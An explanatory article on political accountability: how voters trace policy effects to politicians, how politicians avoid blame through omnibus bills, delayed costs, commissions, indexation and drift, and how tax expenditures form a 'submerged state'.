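# Policy traceability, the submerged state and citizens' awareness of AI delegation

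## What must voters work out before they can blame a politician for a policy's effects?

Policy traceability is the degree to which people can connect an effect they have noticed to a government action, and that action to a particular politician or party. Political scientists developed the idea to explain how members of the United States Congress vote, but the problem arises under any elected government. Citizens who dislike what a policy has done to them can vote against the people responsible, provided they know that the policy did it and who those people are, but often they don't. A family may notice its food bill rising and never think of trade policy. A commuter may know that the government closed a railway line but not which party voted for it. Traceability also depends on visibility, the degree to which people affected by a policy notice its effect.

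The standard account of both is R. Douglas Arnold's *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990). Arnold, a political scientist at Princeton, had studied at Yale under David Mayhew, whose 1974 book portrayed members of Congress as single-minded seekers of re-election. According to Princeton University's *Honors Faculty Members Receiving Emeritus Status* (2019), Arnold adopted Mayhew's ideas but shifted the emphasis to when Congress succeeds in representing the public and when it fails. The book won the main prize in congressional studies in 1991, and scholars in the field adopted the term "chains of traceability".

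Arnold asked why Congress, which regularly passes laws that benefit one group or district at everyone else's expense, sometimes passes laws that serve the general public. Legislators who want to be re-elected have an obvious reason to please an organised group that is watching them. It is harder to explain why they would ever side with people who are not watching, as most people are not. Clinton and Tessin (2008) treat it as common knowledge that Americans seldom know how their own representative voted on the many questions Congress takes up. They also looked for "fire alarm" oversight, in which citizens can ignore politics most of the time because somebody will alert them when it matters, and found little evidence of it.

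### Voting with an eye on people who are not watching

Arnold argued that legislators respond to opinions voters might form later, as well as those they already hold. He distinguished attentive publics, who know that an issue is on the agenda and have a view about it, from inattentive publics, who have no firm view but would form one if somebody drew their attention to it. Before voting, a legislator estimates what inattentive people would think if they found out, and how likely it is that someone will tell them. Arnold called the person who tells them an instigator, and the usual example is the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. According to *R. Douglas Arnold* (2010), an unsigned chapter-by-chapter summary of the book, legislators may simply ask themselves how an opponent could use a particular vote against them in the next race.

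Wikisum's *Arnold*, a set of old graduate-student notes whose host does not vouch for their accuracy, describes the calculation more fully. The legislator identifies every public that might care, estimates the direction and intensity of its actual or potential preferences, and estimates the chance that potential preferences will become real ones. The legislator then weights each public by its size and gives extra weight to loyal supporters. Other considerations settle the vote only if the alternatives look equal on this score. The claim is only that members of Congress behave roughly as if they made this calculation.

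This makes accountability hard to measure. If legislators drop a painful proposal because voters might have traced the pain to them, voters have nothing to trace, and surveys will show that the public knows nothing about the matter. An ignorant public may therefore have a good deal of control, or none at all if legislators judge correctly that an effect is too faint or remote for anyone to stir people up about it.

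Few studies directly test whether politicians consider traceability. *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives*, a preprint on two survey experiments, found that political elites respond to it when they weigh one policy against another, while prospective voters are indifferent. This is consistent with Arnold's account, since a policy's sponsor has good reason to care about being easy to identify, even if that gives voters little reason to like the policy more or less. However, these are answers to survey questions, and legislators facing a real vote must also consider party leaders and donors.

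### Noticing the effect

In *When Effect Becomes Cause*, Pierson (1993) restated the argument of Arnold's 1990 book as two conditions that must hold before a policy can draw a response from the mass public. The policy must be visible, meaning that voters notice an outcome that leads them to ask what caused it. It must also be traceable, meaning that they can link that outcome to something government did. Pierson's critical point is that both can vary independently of a policy's actual impact, so a policy can do serious damage that few people notice, while a minor one can cause an uproar.

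In *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects*, Hamel (2024) quotes Arnold's examples of effects that people can hardly miss: ten percent inflation, the loss of a job, a new tax, and the termination of a student loan. Hamel contrasts these with a policy that lowers the price of bread by a few cents, which even the most regular customer would probably not notice.

People notice large effects more readily than small ones, though they seem to judge size relative to what they are used to. This is how the Wikisum notes explain the fierce reaction to a proposed gasoline tax of only ten cents a gallon. People also notice effects more readily when they arrive soon after a decision. Contact with others in the same position, which Arnold called proximity, helps too. Many people first become conscious of a recession when a neighbour loses a job. Pierson gives the examples of dairy farmers and of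 homeowners beside a toxic dump. Both groups talk among themselves and so learn that they share a problem. People whose disability benefits have been cut mostly have no such network. A loss that falls on one town can therefore produce a protest movement, while the same total loss spread across scattered individuals may draw no protest. An instigator can partly make up for the lack of contact by telling people what they have in common.

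These factors combine in a teaching exercise from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Policy-Relevant Institutions*, in which students imagine a member of Congress who has read Arnold and must rescue Social Security, the federal pension system. The options include cutting benefits immediately and changing the number of working years counted in the benefit formula. By Arnold's reasoning, the immediate cut is much riskier. Millions of retirees would receive a smaller payment the next month and could compare it with the previous one. Changing the formula would lower the future payments of younger workers, who have not yet received any benefits to compare them with.

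A benefit that never arrives is the hardest for voters to notice. The chapter summary gives an example from Arnold's study of energy policy. Early deregulation could have given American consumers lower prices, but consumers did not notice the missed opportunity, and legislators could attend to producers instead. Once price controls were holding prices down, lifting them would have caused a large, immediate rise that everybody would have seen. Congress therefore found the controls very difficult to remove, even though the long-term gains would have been high.

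Taxation offers the longest historical record for the claim that visibility matters. Pierson cites Harold Wilensky, who argued that how a government collects taxes may matter more politically than how much it collects, because voters see indirect taxes less clearly than income tax. Pierson also cites the historian Paul Kennedy on the wars between Britain and France from 1660 to 1815. Kennedy argued that Britain raised more revenue from a smaller population with less resentment, partly because excise duties were hidden in the prices of a few basic goods and customs duties appeared to hurt foreigners. These comparisons are only suggestive, because Britain and France differed in many ways besides their taxes, and Pierson himself says Wilensky's argument would be important "if correct".

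### From the effect to a name

Pierson separates two questions that voters must still answer after they notice an effect. They must work out whether government policy produced it, and which politician or party was responsible for that policy. A voter who doesn't notice the effect, or can't answer either one of these questions, cannot reward or punish anyone for it.

Whether people connect an outcome to government depends largely on what Arnold called the causal chain, the steps between a government decision and the effect a citizen experiences. Pierson's example of a short chain is abortion law, which directly determines a pregnant woman's options. Pierson's example of a long one is education policy, which may affect a country's economic competitiveness, but only through schools, teachers, pupils and employers over a couple of decades, and something else could account for the result at every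 stage. A chain is longer when it has more stages or when it is less certain that one stage leads to the next. A policy's early effects are therefore easier to trace than the later effects they produce.

Delay lengthens the chain as well, because other events crowd in between decision and result. It also dulls people's response to effects that they know about in advance. In *Does Timing Matter?*, subjects considered a hypothetical reform of Social Security and gave its benefits less weight the further off they lay. The main reason was uncertainty about the future, in particular doubt that government would use the money wisely, and not plain impatience. (The study measured support for a proposal, which is a different thing from blame for a result.)

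Intermediaries also make the government's role harder to see. Hamel contrasts food stamps, which the government loads every month onto a card it issues, with student loans that private banks made under a federal guarantee. A borrower who deals only with a bank has little reason to think about the federal government.

Voters can trace a new tax on wages more easily than a tariff that slightly raises the price of shoes. The wage tax appears on the first month's payslip, labelled as a tax, so the worker hardly has to reason at all. The tariff is a duty that importers pay at the port. They recover some of it from wholesalers, domestic shoemakers find that they can charge a little more too, and shops adjust their prices at their own pace, while rents, wages and exchange rates are also changing. The customer sees only the final price. Pierson observes that consumers may dislike the price but are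 unlikely to attribute it to trade policy. Producers see a direct link between the tariff and their own profits and are much more likely to act. The legislator who sets the tariff can therefore expect to hear from shoemakers but not from shoe buyers.

The contrast depends on the tariff being small and obscure. If a president goes on television to announce sweeping tariffs and the opposition campaigns against them, instigators on both sides have done most of the tracing for the customer. Traceability depends on the political setting as well as the policy, so the same instrument can be easy to trace one year and hard to trace another.

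Voters who blame "the government" for a policy must still work out which politicians were responsible before they can vote against them. Hamel points out that even people who know where a benefit came from cannot vote on it if leaders of both parties backed the policy. Pierson's example of voters being unable to connect a policy to particular politicians is the American savings and loan crisis, in which the collapse of lending institutions cost the Treasury enormous sums. The legislative history was so intricate that even the angriest taxpayer had practically no way to know whom to hold accountable. Individual legislators' roles are hard to see even when the history is simple. According to *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025), most people know too little to trace policies back to their own representative unless the representative publicises the connection, and representatives publicise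 what they expect people to like. Politicians can also choose policy designs that hide their part in a loss.

Each of these links depends on what voters believe. Hamel stresses that people vote according to whether they perceive government to be responsible, whether or not it is. In Pierson's account, Arnold acknowledged that building causal chains is a "subjective process". Voters can complete a false chain and vote out an incumbent over a price rise that began abroad. A politician may therefore fear blame for things beyond anyone's control and escape it for things he or she did.

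### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a policy leaves 1,000 voters worse off, and that 50% of them notice. That is 500 people. Of those, 40% blame government, which leaves 200. Of those 200, 30% name the right politician, which leaves 60. So 6% of the people whom the policy harmed have completed the chain:

0.50 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.06

The multiplication illustrates Arnold's argument but is not his formula. He reasoned in words, and according to Princeton's sketch of his career, it was still not obvious in the early 2000s how to express his insights in game theory. The arithmetic shows how quickly moderate losses at each link compound. The table applies it to the cases above, again with invented figures.

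| Invented case | Notice the effect | Of those, blame government | Of those, name the right politician | Complete the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy above | 50% | 40% | 30% | 6% |
| The same policy after an opponent campaigns on it | 80% | 80% | 60% | 38% |
| A new tax on wages | 95% | 95% | 40% | 36% |
| A small tariff on shoes | 20% | 10% | 30% | 0.6% |

If all 1,000 voters noticed the effect and nothing else changed, the share completing the chain would rise only from 6% to 12%. An opponent's campaign raises the share much more because it works on all three links at once, telling people that they have lost something, that government took it and that the incumbent voted for it. In Arnold's account, a prudent legislator has to worry about that 38% even while the share is still 6%.

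Someone filling in such a table with real data could not multiply the results of three separate surveys of the whole population, because each percentage after the first describes only the people who got past the previous link. People who follow politics closely are likely to do better at every link, and multiplying population averages would miss that overlap. Reaching the end of the chain also does not determine how someone votes. Some of the 60 would never have supported the incumbent, and others will care more about something else.

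### Votes on effects and votes on positions

Voters can hold politicians to account without tracing a policy's effects. According to the chapter summary, Arnold described four rules that a citizen might follow, which differ in whether the citizen judges parties or candidates, and whether by their positions or their performance. Someone who votes on party positions needs to know only where the parties stand, while someone who votes on candidates' positions needs to know something about what the candidates have said or how they have voted. Either can judge a politician before a policy has had any effect, as when a voter rejects a legislator for supporting a war the morning after the vote.

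In performance voting, citizens judge past results. To judge the party in power, they need a rough sense of whether conditions are getting better or worse, and they need to know which party controls the government. This is a fairly crude kind of tracing, and when control is divided, people usually treat the president's party as the one in power. Judging an individual incumbent is far more demanding. A citizen must observe an effect, plausibly connect it to a law, and connect that law to something the representative did, such as a recorded vote or work on a committee.

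Position voting looks easier, and there is some evidence that people manage it. According to notes on *Constituents' Responses to Congressional Roll Call Voting*, voters guessed their representatives' recorded votes correctly about 72% of the time on average, and were more likely to support a representative whose record, as they perceived it, matched their own preferences. Party labels could reconcile this with Clinton and Tessin's remark that citizens rarely know how their representatives vote. A voter who knows that the representative is a Republican can guess many votes without having heard of any of them, and if individual errors mostly cancel out, the electorate as a whole may act as though it were well informed. However, tossing a coin would get about half of such yes-or-no questions right, so 72% still reflects considerable ignorance. A party label helps least on votes where a representative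 breaks with the party or where the parties agree.

Voters who judge politicians by their positions, rather than by the effects of their policies, also reward them for what sounds right. If a bill has a popular aim, people may read a vote against it as opposition to the aim, even when the legislator's objection is that the bill will not work. People are also wary of policies when they do not understand how those policies would achieve their goal. The chapter summary gives the example of tradable pollution permits, which are efficient but attract less support than strict regulation. Voters can avoid this mistake by judging results instead, but they have to wait for the results and be able to trace them to the politicians responsible.

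Arnold wrote about an electorate that paid more attention to individual members of Congress than today's does. Egan and Prior (2023), in *Logic with Polarized Parties, Changing Media, and Motivated Reasoners*, argue that his assumptions about voters now need significant modification. People associate incumbents more tightly with their parties, have less information about incumbents and policy outcomes, and are more inclined to reason towards conclusions that suit their side. Egan and Prior maintain that the real consequences of policies still matter to voters, though party labels and primary elections matter more than they used to. These changes probably help voters trace the three links in some ways and hinder them in others. A voter can blame a party more easily than an obscure member of a subcommittee. But a committed partisan may start with the politician to blame and work back to an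 effect, which is a poor way of finding out who did what.

### Policy feedback

Whether people see government's role in what happens to them also affects politics long after a law has passed. The effect of an existing policy on later political attitudes, participation and votes is called policy feedback. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider described the idea in a 1935 book about tariffs, writing that "new policies create a new politics". Pierson distinguished two ways it can happen. Policies give people resources and incentives, and they also inform people about what government does and for whom, which depends on visibility and traceability. *Policy Makes Mass Politics* (Campbell, 2012) describes how Social Security helped turn older Americans from the least politically active age group into the most active. The pensions gave them money and free time, visibly tied their well-being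 to a government program, and gave interest groups a reason to mobilise them. Older Americans then defended the program when it was threatened. Effects on attitudes are harder to find. The welfare reform of 1996 introduced work requirements and time limits that most of the public had wanted, but people became no more favourable to the program, its recipients or the Democratic Party. Campbell suggests that many of them may not have known about the reform. Hamel notes that most studies of feedback on voting have examined programs in which government provides the benefit directly. This leaves a gap in the evidence on Arnold's theory, because a study confined to traceable programs cannot show whether traceability caused the effect.

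## How do politicians make their responsibility harder or easier to see?

Politicians who write a law control many of the things that determine whether voters can trace it, including when its effects begin, who sets the amounts, and how many separate votes their colleagues must cast. Wikisum's notes on Arnold describe procedural strategies that coalition leaders use to break the link between a politically risky law and its effects. Coalition leaders are the legislators or outside activists who assemble a majority for a bill. Legislators who agree with the bill may still fear the next election, so the leaders look for a procedure that makes it safer to vote yes.

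Hiding responsibility can serve the public. The notes list gasoline rationing, the deregulation of oil and natural gas, President Reagan's spending cuts and the reform of the tax system as measures that needed procedural help. Some of these imposed losses on well-organised groups for a wider benefit, which is the kind of law Arnold wanted to explain. But a politician who merely wants to escape punishment can use the same procedures.

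### Why politicians fear blame more than they want credit

Political scientists use the term blame avoidance for choices that make voters less likely to hold a politician responsible for losses. The term comes from R. Kent Weaver, who argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains.

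Suppose, for illustration, that a reform gives $100 each to 1,000 voters and takes $100 each from 1,000 others. If 10% of the winners reward the incumbent and 20% of the losers punish the incumbent, the incumbent gains 100 votes and loses 200. The reform would have to help two people for every one it hurt for the incumbent to break even. In *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, Weaver (2013) separated two reasons for this imbalance. People mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, and they pay more attention to negative information. So the losers from a reform are probably angrier than the winners are grateful, and probably also more likely to have heard about it.

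The 1986 article lists several ways politicians respond. They can keep an issue off the agenda, find a scapegoat, pass the decision to somebody else, or defect to the popular side once they see where opinion is going. They may also give up their own discretion, even when using it would have won them votes.

Politicians can try to avoid blame before anyone complains or afterwards. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) call these anticipatory and reactive blame avoidance. The distinction helps reconcile blame avoidance with the finding in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) that executives who accept responsibility during a crisis fare better with the public than those who try to deflect it. In a crisis, people are already asking who is responsible. A politician who designed a policy so that nobody would ask has no need to accept or deflect responsibility. The tactics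 in the rest of this section are mostly anticipatory.

### Avoiding a separate vote

A recorded vote on a single question gives a challenger something simple to put in an advertisement. Legislators can avoid such a vote by combining many measures in an omnibus bill. A member who votes for the whole bill can claim to have supported its popular parts and tolerated the others.

Reagan's spending cuts of 1981 are the classic case. House Democratic leaders opposed the package and wanted members to vote separately on cuts to different groups of programs. Reagan's supporters defeated that procedure 217 to 210, and the House then approved the cuts as one package. Both sides evidently expected members to find it harder to cut popular programs one at a time than to support the president's budget as a whole.

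Members of Congress have used similar methods to raise their own salaries. According to the Wikisum notes, they have hidden pay rises in riders, which are provisions attached to unrelated bills. In 1989 a 51% rise was due to take effect unless both houses voted against it, so members could have received the money by doing nothing. Talk-radio hosts and Ralph Nader explained this to the public, and Congress hurriedly voted the rise down. Without that publicity, the rise would probably have taken effect.

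Voting for an omnibus bill also carries a risk for legislators, because a challenger can pick any provision and truthfully say the incumbent voted for it. Combining provisions in one bill works best for legislators when people hear mainly about the popular ones.

### Benefits first, costs later

Congress increased Social Security benefits by 20% in a law that President Nixon signed on July 1, 1972. The sponsors had attached the increase to a bill on the federal debt limit, which Congress could hardly refuse to pass. The political scientist Edward Tufte described what followed in *Political Control of the Economy* (1978). Retirees received the larger payments in October, a month before the presidential election, along with a printed notice that named Nixon. Higher payroll taxes began in January, so retirees saw the benefit and knew whom to thank before they voted, while workers felt the cost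 only after the election.

Congress can also delay a cost for decades. A 1983 law raised the age for a full Social Security pension from 65 to 67, but the change first affected people who turned 65 in 2003, and it applies in full only to those born in 1960 or later. By the time workers felt the change, most of the legislators who had voted for it had left Congress.

A long delay gives opponents time to cancel the cost. The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health insurance law, included a tax on expensive employer health plans that was to start in 2018. Congress postponed the tax twice and repealed it in 2019 before the government collected anything. Legislators who put off a cost to protect themselves may therefore lose the savings.

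### Giving the decision to somebody else

Closing a military base saves the country money but hurts one town badly. Members of Congress from such towns used to fight closures individually, so Congress had independent commissions choose the bases. A commission's list of closures took effect automatically unless Congress rejected the whole list, so no member had to vote to close any particular base. Members could also vote against a list they knew would survive, as 85 members of the House did in 2005, when 324 voted to keep it. They could then tell their constituents they had fought the closure, while the government still saved the money.

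Weaver (2013) counts the base closures among the successes of this approach, along with the commission whose proposals formed the basis of the 1983 Social Security law. But that commission nearly failed, and it succeeded under the threat that within months Social Security would be unable to pay full benefits. Weaver judges that commissions have failed far more often than they have succeeded. They work when the parties roughly agree on the substance and need "a collective fig leaf" against angry voters. When the parties disagree about goals, neither will let a commission decide.

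Delegating a decision seems to shift some of the blame. In survey experiments reported in *Heuristics and Political Accountability in Complex Governance* (Bertelli and Van Ryzin, 2020), people became less willing to vote for a politician when they could see that a policy had turned out badly. The penalty was smaller when they could identify an administrator responsible for carrying it out. This suggests that a visible official protects politicians better than an anonymous office does, because people have someone else to blame. Voters are not necessarily wrong to shift blame in this way, since administrators make their own mistakes, though politicians choose how much authority and money to give them.

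Presidents hide decisions from Congress as well as from voters. *The Traceability of Presidential Policymaking in the Face of Congressional Sanctioning* examined presidential directives issued between 1981 and 2020, including unpublished memoranda. Presidents who faced a hostile Congress issued fewer executive orders and relied more on directives that were harder to trace. With a friendly Congress, they could act more publicly and gain any electoral benefit.

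### Giving the decision to a formula

Politicians can also arrange for nobody to make the decision. Under indexation, a law ties an amount such as a pension to a statistic such as the price level, so the amount changes without further legislation. When Weaver studied indexation in *Automatic Government* (1988), programs with indexing provisions made up more than a third of the federal budget. This was puzzling, because legislators who index a benefit give up the chance to vote for popular increases in it.

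Social Security shows what they gave up. Before 1972, according to IPI, a free-market think tank, Congress adjusted benefits from time to time, and party and presidential politics led to dramatic increases. Each one required a bill, a vote and a president's signature, so there were plenty of people to thank. The 1972 law that raised benefits by 20% also introduced automatic annual increases, which began in 1975. Government statisticians now compare average consumer prices in the third quarter of the year with the same quarter of the last year that produced an increase. If the price index has gone from 300 to 309, the calculation is:

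309 ÷ 300 − 1 = 0.03

Benefits rise by 3% in January. If the index has fallen, they stay the same. Somebody who asks which politician chose the 3% will not find one. The nearest answer is the Congress of 1972, which chose a rule without knowing what amounts it would produce. (Giving such a decision to an AI system would go a step further, since legislators would not have written the rule either.)

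Weaver argues that politicians often gave up credit because they worried more about blame. Legislators who set benefits themselves will anger retirees if the increase is too small and taxpayers if it is too large. Some fiscal conservatives also supported indexation to stop the parties from outbidding each other. Weaver compares Social Security, food stamps, congressional pay, dairy price supports, the minimum wage and income tax brackets, and finds that the effects of indexing differed substantially between programs.

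A formula can make responsibility easier to see, as it did with tax brackets. Suppose a higher tax rate starts at $30,000 and a worker earns $29,000. If prices and wages both rise by 10%, the worker earns $31,900 and pays the higher rate on $1,900, although the salary buys no more than before. Governments collected extra revenue this way without anyone voting for a tax rise. In 1981, Congress decided to index the brackets to inflation from 1985, so politicians who wanted more income tax after that generally had to vote for it.

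Politicians gain most from a formula when it will impose losses. Several European countries have laws that automatically cut pensions or raise contributions when people live longer or pension finances worsen. In Weaver's account, policymakers want these adjustments to happen, but with "clean hands" and at a time when voters can no longer punish them. Politicians can still change the formulas, however. In both Sweden and Germany, they softened automatic pension cuts as elections approached, though they did not remove them entirely.

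The United States had a similar experience with sequestration, a set of automatic spending cuts that Congress designed to be so unpleasant that the parties would agree on something better. They didn't, and the cuts began in March 2013. In April the aviation agency put air traffic controllers on unpaid leave, which delayed flights across the country. Within about a week, Congress passed a law that let the agency move money to end the delays, but cuts to preschool places for poor children continued. Members of Congress had not voted for either cut specifically, and the automatic formula obscured who had chosen them. But people still noticed the flight delays, which were immediate and affected thousands of passengers sitting in airports together.

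### Doing nothing

Indexation changes the numbers in a law to keep its effect the same. *The More It Changes, the More It Stays the Same*, a law chapter on the subject, gives this as one reason to favour indexation. Without it, changing circumstances can alter a law's effect while its rules stay the same, which the political scientist Jacob Hacker called policy drift.

In a 2004 article, *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, Hacker argued that American social programs had come to protect people against a smaller share of the risks they faced, even though nobody had repealed them. Jobs had become less secure, families had changed, and employers were providing less health coverage and shifting the risk of pension investments onto workers. Other scholars had observed that conservative governments rarely managed to repeal major programs, and had concluded that the welfare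 state was resilient. Hacker replied that they were looking at the wrong thing. Opponents could weaken these programs without a majority for repeal by blocking attempts to update the rules, which is much easier in a system where a bill can fail at many points.

The federal minimum wage is the simplest example. It does not adjust automatically, and Congress left it at $7.25 an hour after July 2009. By late 2025 prices had risen by about half, so the minimum wage had lost about a third of its purchasing power. A bill to cut the wage to $4.80 would have had roughly the same effect, but it would have needed a sponsor and a recorded vote in each house, and newspapers would have reported it. Under drift, the hourly wage on the payslip never falls, so a worker who feels poorer is more likely to blame grocery prices than Congress.

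Even a worker who understands all this has trouble finding someone to punish. Voters can see who supported a bill that passed, but to blame someone for a law that Congress never passed, they must imagine what would have happened otherwise and work out who prevented it. In 2019 the House passed a bill to raise the minimum wage to $15. The Senate's leaders limited the agenda, in Weaver's sense, by never bringing the bill to a vote, so individual senators had no vote to defend.

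Sometimes, though, people can easily trace a failure to act. An increase in federal subsidies for private health insurance expired at the end of 2025 because Congress did not extend it. Democrats had forced a 43-day government shutdown over the issue that autumn, and an extension failed in a recorded Senate vote in December. The increase ended on a set date, people's monthly premiums jumped, and Democrats were eager to explain why. The minimum wage, by contrast, lost its value gradually, with no deadline to force anyone to take a position.

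### The timing of the 2025 Medicaid changes

On July 4, 2025, President Trump signed a large budget law that its sponsors called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It combined tax cuts, border spending, and reductions in health and food assistance, so members of Congress cast one final vote on the whole package. Its provisions also have very different starting dates.

The change that attracted the most attention was to Medicaid, the health insurance program for people on low incomes that the federal government and the states fund together. Section 71119 requires many adults aged 19 to 64 to show that they complete 80 hours a month of work, study, training or volunteering. The requirement applies mainly to people who gained coverage when states expanded Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the effects of legislation for Congress, expected it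 to leave about 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034.

As enacted, the law requires states to apply the rule by January 1, 2027, 59 days after the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. States may start sooner, and Nebraska announced that it would start in May 2026. The health secretary may give a state until the end of 2028 if it is making a good-faith effort to comply.

| Provision of the 2025 law | When it starts | Relative to the November 2026 elections |
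|---|---|---|
| Tax deductions for tips and overtime pay | Income from January 2025, with claims from early 2026 | Before |
| Stricter work rules for food stamps | On signing, in July 2025 | Before |
| Medicaid work requirement | By January 1, 2027 | 59 days after the elections, unless a state starts early |
| States begin to pay part of the cost of food stamps | October 2027 | 11 months after |
| New charges for some Medicaid patients | October 2028 | 23 months after, and a month before the next presidential election |

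Democrats said that Republicans had scheduled the Medicaid losses for after the midterms to protect themselves, but the sponsors explained the timing differently. The House committee that drafted the Medicaid requirement had originally set it to begin in January 2029. Fiscal conservatives, including Representative Chip Roy of Texas, objected to waiting so long for the savings and helped block the bill in another committee. Speaker Mike Johnson defended the delay, saying states needed time to rebuild their eligibility systems. Republican leaders then made the deadline two years earlier to satisfy the conservatives.

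This history partly supports both accounts. States needed to build systems that could check people's working hours, and the bargaining moved the losses earlier. But both the original and final dates fell shortly after a national election. Congress also showed less concern about preparation for the tax deductions, which applied to income people had already earned. The tax agency had so little time that it left the standard wage forms for 2025 unchanged. However, a tax deduction is easier to administer than a monthly work test, so the comparison isn't decisive.

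The other dates in the law do not fit a plan to hide every loss until after an election. The stricter food stamp rules began immediately, and the new Medicaid charges are due just before a presidential election. States also had to start notifying people about the work requirement by the end of August 2026, so some of those affected should have received a letter before they voted. Most people subject to the requirement would still not feel it until after the midterms, but the dates do not show that its sponsors chose the deadline for that reason.

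### Do legislators really think about traceability?

It is hard to infer a politician's motives from a single law, because a starting date or a procedure nearly always has an administrative justification. An experiment can avoid this problem by changing how traceable a policy is and seeing whether people's opinion of it changes. *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives* (Matto Mildenberger and Alexander Sahn, *Legislative Studies Quarterly*, November 2025) took this approach and found that political elites responded to traceability but prospective voters did not.

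They distinguished the traceability of a policy from the traceability of the problem it addresses. People can connect a flood to politicians if it follows years of neglected levee repairs, but not if extraordinary rain alone caused it. The gap between elites and voters appeared for both kinds of traceability. The two groups had similar preferences about the policies' other attributes, which makes it less likely that elites simply have different tastes in policy and more likely that they were thinking about their own position.

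The result supports Arnold's claim about legislators, but it doesn't show that voters can trace effects. Elites might avoid traceable losses because they overestimate how much voters notice. The responses of prospective voters don't show that tracing fails, either. Someone who ignores traceability when choosing between two policies might still work out who was responsible after losing money. To test that, researchers would have to compare whom people blame for similar losses caused through short and long causal chains.

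### Claiming credit

Politicians want voters to trace popular results back to them. In credit claiming, a politician tells voters that he or she is personally responsible for something they value, such as a new law or money for a local fire station. The internet has made this nearly free, yet effective lawmakers do no better in general elections than ineffective ones. In *Credit Claiming and Accountability for Legislative Effectiveness*, Simas, Kistner and colleagues (2025) considered two possible reasons, that voters don't believe the claims or that they never see them.

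Politicians' credit claims are fairly informative, because members of Congress who make more of them have usually done more, even if some individual claims are false. Simas and colleagues used software to classify members' newsletters, tweets and Facebook posts from 2009 to 2022, and compared them with a standard score of how far each member's bills had advanced. Members with a 1% higher score made roughly 0.2% more credit claims. The relationship also held, somewhat more weakly, when they compared the same member across years.

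People also tend to believe credit claims. In an experiment with 1,380 respondents, nearly 60% of those who read a credit claim from an invented legislator thought he at least probably meant what he said. Respondents rated legislators who claimed credit as more effective than those who only stated a position. However, an earlier experiment with 1,000 respondents and vaguer messages found no clear difference between claiming credit and stating a position. Voters may give a politician some credit just for talking about a subject.

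Outside the experiments, Simas and colleagues found no sign that members who claimed credit more often had higher approval among their constituents overall. Few constituents see the messages. In 2021 and 2022, the average House member had a Facebook following less than 5% the size of the district's population, and some of those followers lived elsewhere. The average post received 892 views, but posts that claimed credit for work on legislation averaged 229, and posts that claimed credit for local funding averaged 112. A House district has about 760,000 residents, so a post with 229 views reached at most about three in every 10,000 of them.

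Voters can learn about a benefit in other ways, especially if it is close to where they live. Brian Hamel and Lanie Richards found that money for local projects was associated with a modestly higher vote for incumbents in geographically smaller districts, but not in larger ones (abstract in Lewis, 2025, *Institutional Lockdown*). In a smaller district, more people live near any given project and can see it for themselves.

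Accusations can still reach people even though few read credit claims. Simas and colleagues measured messages that mostly reach people who have chosen to follow a politician. A challenger can buy television advertising that reaches people who follow no politicians. If Weaver is right about negativity, those people will give the attack more attention than they would have given the incumbent's good news.

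## What is the submerged state, and why do its beneficiaries overlook government?

Politicians get little credit for a benefit if its recipients think it came from somewhere else. Suzanne Mettler, a political scientist at Cornell University, noticed this when she compared two generations that had received federal help with education. In the late 1990s she interviewed Sam Marchesi, a builder who had trained under the G.I. Bill, the 1944 law that paid for veterans' education. Marchesi thanked God that the government "had the doors open for us". Mettler's own students had used tax credits, tax-free savings accounts and subsidised loans, but few recognised that government had helped them, she wrote in *20000 leagues under the state* (Washington Monthly, 2011).

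Mettler calls the programs her students had used the "submerged state". The term covers public benefits that reach people through the tax code or private organisations, so that recipients have trouble seeing government's role. She set out the idea in an article, *Reconstituting the Submerged State* (2010), and in a book the following year.

Benefits in the tax code are called tax expenditures, which are public subsidies given as tax reductions instead of payments. The legal definition in the U.S. Treasury's *Tax Expenditures Fiscal Year 2027* covers revenue that the government loses through special deductions, exemptions, credits, lower rates and deferrals. Other benefits pass through private organisations. Banks, for example, made federally guaranteed student loans until Congress ended new lending of this kind in 2010. Medicare, the health insurance program for older people, also pays private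 insurers to cover some of its members. *Who Says They Have Ever Used A Government Social Program?* (Mettler and Koch, 2012) reports that by 2010, 24% of people on Medicare dealt with an insurance company instead of the government.

Health insurance from an employer combines the two routes. In Marketplace's *The safety net you didn’t know existed*, Mettler explains that workers owe no income tax on the money their employers spend on their insurance, though they would if they received it as wages. To the worker, the arrangement looks like a benefit of the job.

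These subsidies are large. Congress's tax estimators expect tax expenditures for individuals and companies to reach $2.3 trillion in the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *JCT Projects Tax Expenditures Will Be $2.3T in 2026*. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *7 key charts on tax breaks* says they cost more in 2025 than any federal spending program, although this compares the total for many tax provisions with individual programs. Mettler's comparison counts only tax expenditures for households, which came to 7.4% of the economy in 2008, compared with 4.3% for Social Security.

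Nobody seems to have planned the submerged state as a way to hide government. The deduction for mortgage interest was a minor part of the original 1913 income tax, and the tax treatment of employer health insurance grew out of scattered decisions during the Second World War and the 1950s. Politicians later found tax expenditures convenient, partly because they do not go through the yearly process in which Congress approves much of its spending. Republicans could support them without creating a bureaucracy, and Democrats found it easier to assemble a majority for a tax credit than for a new spending program. Between 1981 and 2010, the number of tax expenditures for social purposes rose from 81 to 151.

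### The same $2,000

Suppose, with invented figures, that a couple earns $120,000, pays tax at a flat rate of 20%, and spends $10,000 a year on mortgage interest. The government could let them subtract the interest from their income before it calculates the tax, or it could tax their whole income and send them a cheque for $2,000:

Deduction: 0.20 × (120,000 − 10,000) = 22,000

Cheque: (0.20 × 120,000) − 2,000 = 22,000

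Either way, the couple pays a net $22,000 in tax, and the Treasury has $2,000 less than it would without the subsidy. Neighbours who earn the same and spend the same amount on rent pay $24,000. But the cheque arrives in an envelope with the government's name on it, while with the deduction the couple enters a number on a form and keeps more of its own salary.

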